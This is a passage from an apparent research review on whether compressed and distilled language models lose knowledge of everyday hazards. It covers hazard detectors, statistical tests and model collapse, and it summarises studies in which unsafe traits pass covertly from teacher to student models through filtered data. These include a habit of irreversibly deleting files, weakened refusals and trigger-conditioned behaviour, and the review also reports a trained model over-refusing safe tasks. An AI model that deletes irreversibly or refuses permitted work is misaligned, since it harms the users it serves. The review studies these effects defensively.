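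In *EMBGUARD*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on unstated hazards. They trained two small detectors, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, to judge from a picture whether a proposed action is risky. For instance, watering a plant is harmless unless there is a power strip beneath it. The 15,100 training examples included harmless counterparts, such as the same plant without the power strip or a robot moving the power strip away, so the detectors couldn't succeed by labelling every action risky.

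The table shows how training changed the 4B model. The second and third measures count only risky scenes that the model had correctly flagged.

| | AI-generated pictures, before → after | Real photos, before → after | GPT-5.1, real photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky or not | 58.3% → 71.2% | 47.3% → 54.3% | 55.8% |
| Type of risk | 53.5% → 67.6% | 51.0% → 50.3% | 58.1% |
| The actual hazard | 48.6% → 50.1% | 10.5% → 14.6% | 33.4% |

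Choi and colleagues' 4B detector nearly matched GPT-5.1 at judging whether real photos showed a hazard. Their conclusion that their detectors compete with much larger commercial models holds for this yes-or-no question, but the training hardly improved the model's ability to say what the hazard was. About half of the scenes were harmless, so guessing yes or no would have scored around 50%. People scored 85.6% on a sample of the same test.

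Naming the hazard correctly helps a robot's planner choose the right precaution. When the researchers passed a detector's findings to a model planning a robot's actions, the model chose the right precaution 90.4% of the time if both the type of risk and the hazard were correct. This fell to 58.6% if only the hazard was wrong and to 28.4% if both were wrong.

The improvement on real photos was only about half as large as on AI-generated pictures, even though both tests used the seven kinds of risk that the detectors had trained on. Nobody has shown that the detectors would recognize other kinds. The seven include fire, electricity, falls and toxic substances, but not choking or drowning, which Jindal and colleagues list among the leading causes of preventable death at home. Training on six kinds and testing on the seventh would give a first indication of whether the detectors have learned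 to recognize danger in general or only the kinds they trained on.

On another benchmark, a small model trained to respond to risk still did poorly when danger developed over several pictures. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 40,000 examples of how robots should respond to risk. Its score for choosing a safe response and justifying it rose from 37.3% to 52.2% on single pictures, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 56.1%. On the multi-picture tests, its score rose from 13.1% to 27.4%, far below Opus's 61.5%. The trained model also refused or restricted 71.9% of the safe multi-picture tasks, up from 47.4% before training. HomeGuard, an 8-billion-parameter hazard detector that another team had trained on household tasks, scored 25.7% on single pictures and 20.4% on the multi-picture tests, though its low scores may partly reflect the unfamiliar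 response format.

Special training can therefore help a small model recognize the kinds of danger its makers thought to include, though it also causes more false alarms. Tacit harm knowledge is hard to list in advance, so this approach suits it poorly. A detector shown a running car in a closed garage would also have to infer the presence of carbon monoxide, which is invisible.

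## Can harm knowledge pass through data that never mention it?

Nobody can list every everyday hazard, so it would help if a student model could learn about dangers from examples on other subjects. Something similar happens with preferences. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a model trained only on lists of numbers from another model can pick up that model's preference for a particular animal. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. If knowledge of hazards can pass the same way, a student may learn about hazards that its training examples never mention.

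### Favorite animals and lists of numbers

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the original experiment with open models. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded replies that contained anything but numbers. They then trained a student, a copy of the same model that had not been told it loved the animal, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student then answered 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

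Qwen 2.5 7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training, and in up to 50.4% after training on lists of numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. But the effect was fragile. During training, each list followed a standard instruction telling the model that it was Qwen. When the test omitted this instruction, the same student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers. Training all of the student's weights, instead of only the extra ones added by LoRA, also eliminated the effect. Developers often train all the weights when they distill a model, so subliminal learning may be weaker in practice than in these experiments.

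### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain how unrelated data can carry a trait. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out its core in a few lines. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and further training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. The teacher's outputs on any input then change by about JΔ, where J records how sensitive each output is to each weight. If the student takes one small step to match those outputs, its weights move in proportion to JᵀJΔ. Multiplying this by Δ shows whether the student is moving toward the teacher:

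Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so a small enough step never takes the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs were about.

For example, suppose training changed two of the teacher's weights, one by +0.20 and the other by −0.05. If the next number in a list has a sensitivity of 1 to the first weight and 2 to the second, it changes by 1 × 0.20 + 2 × (−0.05) = 0.10. The student is trained only on this difference, which moves its two weights in proportion to 0.10 and 0.20. Multiplying each of these by the teacher's change in the same weight and adding the results gives 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.20 × (−0.05) = 0.01. This is positive, so the student has moved closer to the teacher overall.

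However, the student's second weight moved in the wrong direction. If a warning about garages depended only on that weight, the student would now be less likely to give it. The theorem rules this out only if the teacher's whole change was one small training step toward giving the warning. If the teacher has learned many things since the two models were identical, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the student will move toward any particular one of them. The student also learns nothing if the outputs it copies don't depend on the weights that changed, because JΔ is then zero.

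The theorem covers only one training step, but real training takes many. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the effect lasts over many steps, using small networks that read handwritten digits. They gave each network three extra, meaningless outputs and trained the teacher to read digits. The student learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It still read 55% of digits correctly on average, where guessing would score 10%. On 78% of steps, its updates pointed very slightly toward better digit reading. When the researchers removed that part of each update, accuracy fell to 10%.

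Reading digits is closer to knowledge than liking wolves is, but the setup made transfer easy. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) argues mathematically that random noise activates more of the network than real images do, and so passes on more. Zhang and Chen tested a more realistic case where the teacher had learned to confuse trousers with sandals and the student copied only the teacher's answers about digits. A very small conventional network passed on about 41% of the confusion. Wider versions passed on less, and networks designed for images passed on almost none.

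### Why a different base model usually blocks the effect

The theorem assumes that both models start from the same weights. If their starting weights differ, the change that makes a student's number lists more like the teacher's may be unrelated to wolves. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes the data as meaningless on their own but informative to a student that shares the teacher's arbitrary internal connections.

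*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces the transfer in the number experiments to a fixed pattern in the models' activations. Telling the teacher that it loves an animal has much the same effect as adding one such pattern to its activations, and the student learns to add a similar pattern to its own. When the team removed the pattern from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect on the student disappeared. The student did not pick up instructions whose effect a single pattern could not imitate.

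This suggests that knowledge of hazards may not pass through data that never mention them. A general tendency to be careful might work like one fixed pattern, but a single pattern seems less likely to hold the fact that sodium bromide, unlike sodium chloride, is poisonous in food.

### Passing on a skill

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, came closest to testing knowledge. They taught a teacher model an arbitrary rule that turns four numbers into four others. A small random network generated the rule, so it could not have been in any model's earlier training data. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered ordinary questions, and they filtered out anything containing digits or words related to the task. They trained a student with the same starting weights on what was left.

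The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the correct answers, compared with 92% for the teacher's and 27% for a simple linear formula fitted to the real data. The student reached 38% only when it learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens. When it learned from the text alone, its predictions explained none of the variation.

Training on text alone strengthened a skill the student already had. After a teacher learned to count letters, a student trained on its answers to unrelated questions improved at letter counting from 27% to as much as 60%. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, about the same as the 9.3% of a control trained on an ordinary teacher's answers. So it may be easier to strengthen a student's existing idea that something is dangerous than to teach it about a danger it has never encountered.

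A useful warning is also conditional, because it applies in the garage but not in the driveway. Dubiński and colleagues found that conditional behavior can partly pass from teacher models to their students. They trained teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained students on the teachers' number lists. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none of the others.

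### Unsafe habits in agents

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) gave a teacher model a habit of deleting files and accounts. They had it plan safe tasks, such as writing reports, and discarded every plan that mentioned deletion. They then gave students trained on the remaining plans ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in a simulated system that carried out their commands.

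| Llama 3.1 8B | Episodes ending in irreversible deletion |
|---|---|
| Before distillation | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained to prefer reversible actions | 11.2% |
| Student of the teacher that liked deleting | 33.9% |

Llama 3.2 3B, which was pruned from the 8B model, also picked up the habit, and its rate rose from 25.0% to 40.9%. Results varied greatly between training runs. In a simpler test that recorded only the first action chosen, three runs with the 8B model gave rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%.

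Dang and colleagues could not identify how the habit passed to the student. The filter had removed between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans, so the student may have learned something from which tasks remained. They also report some transfer from Llama to Qwen, where the first-action rate rose from 16.2% to 25.5%. That is weak evidence, because distilling Llama from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks raised Llama's rate by more, from 1.2% to 16.4%.

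When a teacher deleted things mainly after a trigger phrase, the phrase had no effect on its students, unlike the students that learned when to answer in French. The team suspects that the teacher had learned the conditional habit too weakly.

### How much weakened safety reaches the student

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened the safety of two chat models by different amounts. Each version answered the same harmless prompts, and a student copy of the original model trained on its answers. They defined

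transfer ratio = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (weakened teacher's rate − original teacher's rate)

where each rate is the share of 100 harmful requests that a model complied with. The control student had trained on answers from the original teacher. A ratio of 0 means that none of the weakening passed on, and 1 means that all of it did.

| Weakening of the teacher | Llama 2 7B: teacher → student | Ratio | Qwen 2.5 7B: teacher → student | Ratio |
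|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% → 2% | – | 4% → 6% | – |
| Mild | 14% → 1% | −0.08 | 23% → 12% | 0.32 |
| Moderate | 45% → 5% | 0.07 | 59% → 25% | 0.35 |
| Strong | 94% → 25% | 0.25 | 83% → 41% | 0.44 |
| Very strong | 97% → 33% | 0.32 | 92% → 60% | 0.61 |

Llama students stayed safe until their teacher had almost stopped refusing, while Qwen students got worse with each step. So a developer couldn't use one model's ratio to predict another's.

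The prompts were harmless, but the team filtered the answers only for repetition and other failures. A teacher with weakened safety may write fewer cautions even about harmless subjects, so part of the transfer could be ordinary imitation of a less careful style. The study also measures refusal rather than knowledge of harm.

### Imprinting through correct answers

Tang and Yen (2026) found in *Imprinting* that a teacher's attitude to harm can pass even to students with different base models. They made one version of Qwen3 32B more willing to accept harm to people and another less willing. Both versions and the unaltered model answered science and reasoning questions unrelated to safety. Tang and Yen kept only correct answers and used the same questions to train every student. They then asked each student to choose between pursuing a business goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The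 table shows how often each student avoided the harm.

| Model | Harm-accepting version | Unaltered version | Harm-avoiding version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher itself | 24.9% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B after learning from it | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite 4.1 8B after learning from it | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

The two altered teachers differed by 31 points, and their students differed by 28 and 23 points. The effect was weaker when Tang and Yen used altered versions of a Mistral model as teachers, and Granite's students barely differed.

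The other altered teacher would have chosen differently for about 2% of the tokens in the answers. Excluding those tokens from training cut the gap between students from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. A gap remained when another model paraphrased the answers. Later training to prefer safer replies made students more careful, but those that had learned from the harm-accepting teacher were still less careful than the others.

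The attitude may have passed between model families because written explanations leave more room than number lists for differences that any model can detect. Blank and colleagues note that a pattern added to a model's activations can have some effects that don't depend on the model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also cites evidence that traits can pass between different models when the prompts cover many subjects.

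The test scenarios stated the danger outright, so students didn't need to know about any hazard. Students of the harm-avoiding Qwen teacher also became less willing to pursue the business goal when only property was at risk. They seem to have become more cautious in general, rather than better at recognizing what hurts people.

### Finding a trait nobody was looking for

A developer who doesn't know which traits a student has picked up can't test for them directly. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, propose a way to find one. The same teacher produces data for several tasks, such as number lists, math solutions and news summaries. A separate copy of the student trains on each set, and the team compares how the weights changed. A skill should change the weights by different amounts in different tasks, while a trait that affects everything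 the teacher writes should change them by about the same amount each time. The method therefore weights each direction of change by

average change across tasks / variance of that change

If a trait moves the weights by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in three tasks, its score is 1.0/0.0067, or about 150. A skill that moves them by 1, 2 and 6 scores 3/4.67, or about 0.6, even though its average effect is three times as large.

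Egan and colleagues tested this with animal preferences in Qwen 2.5 7B. Removing the direction they found suppressed the preference without harming performance on the tasks. Greatly amplifying the direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, revealing the trait. The method always returns some direction, even when there is no trait to find. It might also miss knowledge of a particular hazard, because such knowledge is unlikely to affect every task equally.

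### When this could help with hazards

These experiments suggest that a student could gain tacit harm knowledge from data that never mention it, provided the student and teacher start from the same weights. But such a student already has any knowledge in those shared weights, so it could gain only what the teacher has learned since. Many distilled models, including DeepSeek-R1's students, start from different weights from their teachers, so the theorem gives no reason to expect them to gain harm knowledge this way.

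Repairing a compressed model may be more promising. If an engineer quantizes or lightly prunes a model and then distills the original into it, the student starts close to the teacher. By the same algebra, distilling on any text could pull the student's remaining adjustable weights back toward the original, including weights involved in warnings the text never mentions. None of these studies tested this repair, and heavy pruning might move the student too far from the teacher for the approximation to hold.

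The algebra applies equally to content that is true or false, helpful or harmful. A teacher model that wrongly treats sodium bromide as a safe salt substitute could pass on that error as readily as a correct warning. Tang and Yen's student models became more or less careful depending on the teacher, and Dang and colleagues' student models could pick up a preference for reversible actions as well as one for deletion.

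The tests of favorite animals don't distinguish a preference for an animal from greater attention to it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that a student that starts naming owls may have acquired the teacher's preference for them or only the concept of an owl. Similarly, a student that gives more warnings may have learned about particular dangers or only become more likely to warn.

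### Testing knowledge with invented hazards

Researchers could test these explanations by inventing 200 hazards, such as an imaginary cleaning product that gives off poisonous gas on warm metal. They would train a teacher model on a random half of the hazards, have it write about unrelated subjects, and filter out any mention of household products or danger. A student model with the same starting weights as the teacher would then train on the filtered text. A control student would learn from a teacher that had been taught harmless facts about the same products.

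The researchers would then ask both students what happens when someone uses each product in the dangerous way. Suppose the main student describes the danger correctly for 30 of the 100 hazards its teacher knew and 12 of the 100 its teacher didn't know, while the control student gets 10 right in each group. The main student would lead by 20 on the hazards the teacher knew. General caution or lucky guessing would explain about 2 of those, because the main student also leads by 2 on the hazards the teacher didn't know. The other 18 would be knowledge that had passed through unrelated data. The practical questions proposed earlier would test whether the student also uses that knowledge, and the harmless counterparts would test whether it warns needlessly.

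The team should run the experiment once with the teacher's probabilities and once with its text alone, since the arbitrary number rule passed only through probabilities. To test whether distillation can repair a compressed model, they could prune a model until it loses some real warnings, distill the original into it using text that avoids those subjects, and count how many warnings return.

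## How a loss of harm knowledge can be detected

A compressed model can score almost as well as the original on a hazard test while getting dozens of questions wrong that the original got right. Suppose the original answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. The compressed model gets 30 of those wrong but correctly answers 10 that the original missed, so it scores 880. The 10 new correct answers offset a third of the loss, and the resulting drop from 90% to 88% could be mistaken for random variation.

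### Comparing answers one by one

| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 870 | 30 |
| Original wrong | 10 | 90 |

The usual way to compare two percentages treats them as results from two unrelated sets of questions:

z = (0.90 − 0.88) / √(2 × 0.89 × 0.11 / 1,000) ≈ 1.4

where 0.89 is the average of the two scores. Chance would produce a gap this large about 15% of the time, so the comparison is inconclusive. But both models answered the same questions, and the 960 on which they did equally well don't help to show which model is better. McNemar's test uses only the 40 answers that changed. If the changes were random, losses and gains should be about equal, so the test measures how far apart they are:

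χ² = (lost − gained)² / (lost + gained) = (30 − 10)² / 40 = 10

Chance would produce a result this extreme only about 0.2% of the time (p ≈ 0.002). The loss is almost certainly real.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) uses the name "flips" for answers that change in either direction. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate them into drops and "leapfrogs", and show how they combine:

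new score = old score + changed answers × (2f − 1) / N

N is the number of questions and f is the share of changes that are gains. In the example f is 0.25, which gives 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88. When f is 0.5, the score stays the same however many answers change, and McNemar's test would also show no significant difference. A report should therefore always include the number of lost answers as well. Wu and colleagues found that this number can be large even after mild compression.

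McNemar's test also assumes that the questions are independent. If the 1,000 questions covered only 200 hazards, each worded five ways, the 30 losses might come from 6 hazards and the 10 gains from 2. An exact version of the test on those 8 hazards gives p ≈ 0.29, which is no longer convincing evidence of a loss.

### Showing that a loss is small

Developers often want to show that compression did no harm, but a finding of "no significant difference" does not prove it, because a small enough test will almost always give that result. Equivalence testing checks whether the loss is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. The standard version runs two one-sided tests, one for a loss larger than the margin and one for an equally large gain, but only the first matters for safety.

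For paired answers, a good approximation is

largest plausible loss = (lost − gained) / N + 1.645 × √[lost + gained − (lost − gained)² / N] / N

The factor 1.645 sets the risk of wrongly passing a model at 5%. Suppose the developer chose a margin of 4 percentage points:

| | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers lost and gained | 3 and 1 | 30 and 10 |
| Measured loss | 2 points | 2 points |
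| Significant difference? | No | Yes |
| Largest plausible loss | 5.3 points | 3.0 points |
| Loss shown to be under 4 points? | No | Yes |

The short test finds no significant difference but can't rule out a loss of five points. The long test finds a real loss and shows that it is within the four-point margin. Neither test can determine whether that margin is acceptable, because it allows up to 40 more wrong answers per 1,000 and the tests don't measure how many of those would injure someone.

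### Using quality scores to predict safety

Many developers check a compressed model's quality first and test its safety only if the quality has dropped. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this shortcut on 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Eleven versions used AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits. The rest used GGUF, a file format popular on personal computers, at levels as low as about 2 bits.

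The quality measures compared the models' writing with reference answers and checked its coherence. The safety measures covered refusal of harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks, truthfulness and bias. Kadadekar called a version a "hidden danger" if its quality stayed within 2 points of the baseline, or improved, while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Nine of the 45 compressed versions met this definition and a tenth came close. Seven of the nine were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions. These are some of the results, in percentage points:

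| Version | Change in quality (BERTScore) | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 3-bit GGUF | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

A developer who checked only quality would have approved all six. The largest drops are too big for scoring errors to explain, since a second AI judge's labels matched the first's on 89.9% of 11,470 answers.

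It is less clear that rounding caused all of the damage. Rounding should not improve a model's writing by eight points, so something else may have changed too. Kadadekar used different software for the GGUF versions than for the AWQ and GPTQ ones, and a different prompt format could affect both quality and refusal. By the first judge's labels, refusals changed by at most 2.7 points in any 4-bit GGUF version, compared with up to 57 points for AWQ. The smaller drops also depend on how refusals are counted. The 3-bit Llama in the table lost 13.6 points on the study's direct measure, but by the judge's labels no 3-bit version changed by more than 8.2 points, which is below the threshold.

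Kadadekar also paired each quality measure with each safety measure, using both raw scores and changes. In all 36 pairings, the two measures rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others. With six models, though, about 97% of pairings would split this way even if quality and safety were unrelated. An unrelated quality measure still could not substitute for a safety measure, so the practical conclusion holds for refusal. The study did not test whether the models still recognized hazards.

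The wording of refusals gave a warning sign that took less work to check. Versions that refused less often also began their refusals in more varied ways. A score built from four such changes flagged all ten dangerous or nearly dangerous versions and cleared 23 of the 45 versions, though Kadadekar had tuned it on those same versions. The score would be hard to adapt to knowledge of hazards, because models have no stock phrase for mentioning a hazard such as carbon monoxide.

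Perplexity can also stay nearly the same when a model's moral judgment changes. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) adjusted small distilled GPT-2 models to prefer better answers on a test of commonsense morality. The models' scores improved by 5–9%, while perplexity got worse by at most 1.6%. The team designed the repair to leave other behavior unchanged, so this shows only that moral scores can change without a similar change in perplexity. The main results compare the distilled models before and after repair, so they don't show how much was lost in distillation.

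### The distance between two models' probabilities

An answer can become much less likely without changing. In the earlier garage example, teacher and student would both answer "deadly", although their probabilities for the three possible words differed by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. A distance measure can pick up this kind of drift before the answer flips. One of the simplest is total variation:

TV = ½ × Σ |p(w) − q(w)| = ½ × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2

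where p and q are the two models' probabilities for each word w.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured total variation distance for 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models. The average distance over a text was close to the share of positions where the model's most likely next token changed, with a median ratio of 1.05. An average of 0.05 therefore means that the most likely token changed at about 5% of positions.

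Compression reports give Kullback–Leibler divergence more often than total variation, but it is harder to compare across texts because a few tokens can dominate the average. Felicio compared pairs of compressed models across different models and texts. In each pair, one model had changed at least 10% more choices than the other. Kullback–Leibler divergence was lower for the model with more changed choices in 10.8% of pairs, compared with 1.3% for total variation. The study did not include distilled models.

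Neither divergence nor the number of changed choices shows whether a model got worse. Felicio reports two pruned versions of Gemma 3 4B that had about the same divergence on school math problems and had changed nearly the same number of choices. Magnitude pruning had lowered accuracy by 33 points, while Wanda had raised it by 5.

Nikolić and colleagues found the same problem among 28 quantized versions of one Qwen model and 41 of the programming model Devstral. Across all versions, a larger divergence went with a lower benchmark score (rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86). Among versions close to the original, which are the ones people usually choose between, the correlations shrank to 0.00 and −0.24. The team's definition of this group partly produced that result, because they set its boundary where the correlation stopped being significant. But when they instead selected versions that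 kept at least 99% of the original's score, the correlations were still only −0.07 and −0.23. With around 20 versions in each group, the analysis could easily miss a modest correlation.

For harm knowledge, the bigger problem is that warnings are too rare to have much effect on an average such as perplexity. Researchers could avoid this by collecting the original model's warnings, giving the compressed model each reply up to the point where the warning starts, and comparing the two models' probabilities for the next few words. This would detect a warning that had become less likely but had not disappeared. However, it would wrongly count a loss if the compressed model tended to give its warning later in the reply.

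### Rewording the question

A distilled model may answer a question correctly only when the question is in the form it had in training. In *Metamorphic-Based Many-Objective Distillation of LLMs for Code-related Tasks*, Panichella tested this with models that decide whether two pieces of code do the same thing. After small changes that don't affect the code's behavior, such as replacing a parameter's name with a synonym, compressed models were 440% more likely than the original models to answer incorrectly.

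Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025), in *A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code*, found a similar weakness. On the same kind of task, a teacher scored 96.7% and its student 93.1%. When software searched for new variable names that would mislead each model, it succeeded on 17% of the teacher's correct answers and 49% of the student's. But for another teacher and student on a different task, the search succeeded about 80% of the time with both.

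Awal and colleagues then built MetaCompress, which gives teacher and student the same inputs and checks whether they choose the same label, give similar probabilities, are similarly confident, and are equally well calibrated (calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy). The comparison showed discrepancies of up to 62%. MetaCompress doesn't reword the inputs, although people sometimes describe this as a rewording result. The 62% may not be the share of answers that differed, because three of the four checks concern probabilities or confidence.

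Both approaches could work for hazards. A rewording test might replace "car" with "pickup" and "warm up" with "let it run", and check whether the warning remains. The rewording must preserve the hazard, since replacing "garage" with "carport" removes most of the danger. Consistency alone is not enough, because a model that never gives warnings is perfectly consistent. MetaCompress would miss a danger that the teacher also fails to flag, and would count a warning given only by the student as a discrepancy.

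### Looking inside the models

Comparing internal features can help explain a loss, as in the circuit comparisons described earlier, but it is a poor way to detect one. Kadadekar tried four internal measures on the AWQ and GPTQ versions, and none distinguished the dangerous versions from the safe ones. The refusal direction kept a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original in every version, including those whose refusal rate had fallen by more than 60 points. Neurons that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this was equally true of safe and dangerous versions.

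A more promising use is to predict damage before it happens. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, scored each weight by

safety score = sensitivity on safety examples − β × sensitivity on ordinary examples

where sensitivity is the average squared change in the model's error as the weight moves, and β sets the balance between the two. The method adds a similar score for fairness, then keeps the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4. The safety examples were openly harmful requests, so the scores probably locate refusal rather than knowledge of hazards. Using ordinary questions with unstated dangers instead might show which weights the warnings depend on.

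### Wang's Distillation Loss Statement

All these methods depend on someone deciding to test for a loss. Wang's proposed Distillation Loss Statement would make that decision visible. Its eight parts cover what the student model is for, the main score, the other abilities that matter, how the makers tried to preserve them, the difficult cases used for testing, the losses found or left unmeasured, the losses accepted and why, and what users should conclude.

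A household assistant's makers might report that their main score is MMLU, that mentioning unstated hazards also matters, and that the student model omitted 30 of the teacher's 80 warnings on 100 test questions. They would then have to explain why they accept this, or say that the assistant isn't suitable for advice on cars, cleaning products or childcare.

Wang sets no limits on acceptable losses, because a gap that hardly matters in a toy classifier could be serious in a medical assistant. But this lets makers accept almost any loss if they supply a reason. They can also write "not measured" or fail to think of hazards at all. Publishing an equivalence margin before the test would make it harder to adjust the statement to fit a disappointing result.

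### A test for unstated hazards

Nobody seems to have published results for SafeText, or any similar test of unprompted warnings, on the same language model before and after compression. Wee and colleagues came closest by testing quantized models on the Physical Health part of SafetyBench, but its questions are multiple-choice and explicitly about safety. Al Hakim and colleagues found that quantized models were less safe than their originals, especially in languages other than English. However, they define safety as avoiding harmful output, such as offensive or unethical text, rather than knowing what injures people.

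SafeText would need changes to fill the gap. Levy and colleagues kept each scenario the same and varied the advice, which tests whether a model can tell good advice from bad. A test of whether a model notices a hazard should have the model write the advice and vary only the request, as in the earlier garage question and its safe counterpart, the driveway question. The hazards could come from the safety standards and home-insurance surveys that Chang and colleagues used to build their robot scenes, so that the list doesn't depend on what the researchers think of.

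Experts should check both questions in every pair, because the safe twin can be hard to write. For a question about replacing table salt with sodium bromide, the obvious twin is one about potassium chloride, which shops sell as a salt substitute. But potassium chloride can be dangerous for people with kidney disease, so the answer to that question may also need a warning.

A reply should earn credit only if it identifies the danger or removes it, for instance by telling the user to back the car out first. "Be careful" isn't enough. The model passes a pair if it does this for the hazardous request and raises no false alarm about the twin. Here are invented results for 100 pairs:

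| Model | Warned about the hazard | Warned about the safe twin | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 10 | 72 |
| Compressed version A | 60 | 8 | 55 |
| Compressed version B | 90 | 60 | 34 |

Version B gives the most warnings but passes the fewest pairs. *HomeGuard* (2026) is a partial precedent. It scores hazard detectors on 512 unsafe household pictures and counts false alarms on 272 safe ones.

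The researchers should write the pairs after both models have finished training. SafeText's original posts date from 2015 to 2022, so a current model may have been trained on them and could repeat a memorized warning even if it can't recognize the same danger in a new setting. The pairs should use new situations and wording but familiar dangers, because the original model would have had no chance to learn about a new danger. The researchers must also keep the pairs out of the calibration data and any distillation prompts.

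Severity also matters. Suppose a compressed model loses 10 warnings about fatal dangers and gains 30 about minor ones. On 1,000 hazards its score rises from 90% to 92%, a significant improvement by McNemar's test (χ² is again 10). But if a fatal danger counts ten times as much as a minor one, the model has a net loss of 70 points. If each of the 40 changes were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the total would typically move by about √(10 × 10² + 30 × 1²) ≈ 32 points, so a loss of 70 is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.03). Injury records like those behind ASIMOV-2.0 could inform the weights, but choosing them is still a moral judgment, so researchers should also report the results for fatal hazards separately.

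The test would have to be large. With 300 hazards and the same rates of change as in the first example, a model would lose about 9 warnings and gain 3, a difference that chance could easily explain (p ≈ 0.15). The test would also need many fatal hazards. If a compressed model kept its warnings for all 60 fatal hazards in a test, it could still be losing up to 5% of such warnings overall. Ruling out a loss of more than 1% would take about 300 fatal hazards with no lost warnings.

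## Do losses add up over generations of models?

Developers use models to write training data for other models. A sequence in which each model trains at least partly on the output of the one before is called a lineage. A 5% loss of warnings that seems acceptable in one compressed model could compound over a lineage. If each new model learned only from the last one's output and lost 5% of the remaining warnings, about 60% of the original warnings would be left after ten rounds (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

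Nobody seems to have measured how knowledge of what hurts people changes across generations of models. The evidence comes from studies of rare words, invented facts, school tests and refusals, and from a good deal of theory.

### Model collapse

In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output deteriorate, losing rare content first. This is usually called model collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes their simplest case, in which a program fits a bell curve to some data, draws new data from the curve, and fits another curve to the new data. After enough repetitions, the curve shrinks to almost no width and its center drifts away from the true value.

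The same thing happens to words. Suppose a program writes a new text of the same length as an old one by drawing words at random according to how often they appeared in it. A word that appeared once in the old text has about a 37% chance of being missing from the new one, and a word that appeared three times has about a 5% chance. If the program then copies the new text in the same way, a missing word can't come back, and a word that has dropped from three mentions to one is easier to lose. A word that starts with three mentions therefore has about a 40% chance of surviving ten rounds of copying. If the chance of losing it stayed at 5% each round, it would have a 60% chance.

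Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, showed that this collapse depends on throwing the old data away. When they kept the original human data and added each generation's output to it, the models did not collapse.

Researchers still disagree about how serious the problem is, partly because they use the word "collapse" for different things. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) says a model has totally collapsed when it ends up producing a single word. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) uses the term for a much milder outcome, extra error that remains as long as synthetic data make up a fixed share of the training set. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) points out that two researchers can disagree about whether the same results show collapse.

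Researchers also disagree about how fast models collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) calculates that forgetting takes many generations for simple distributions and large samples. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of human data shrinks toward zero, if some standard statistical assumptions hold. It also constructs cases where those assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

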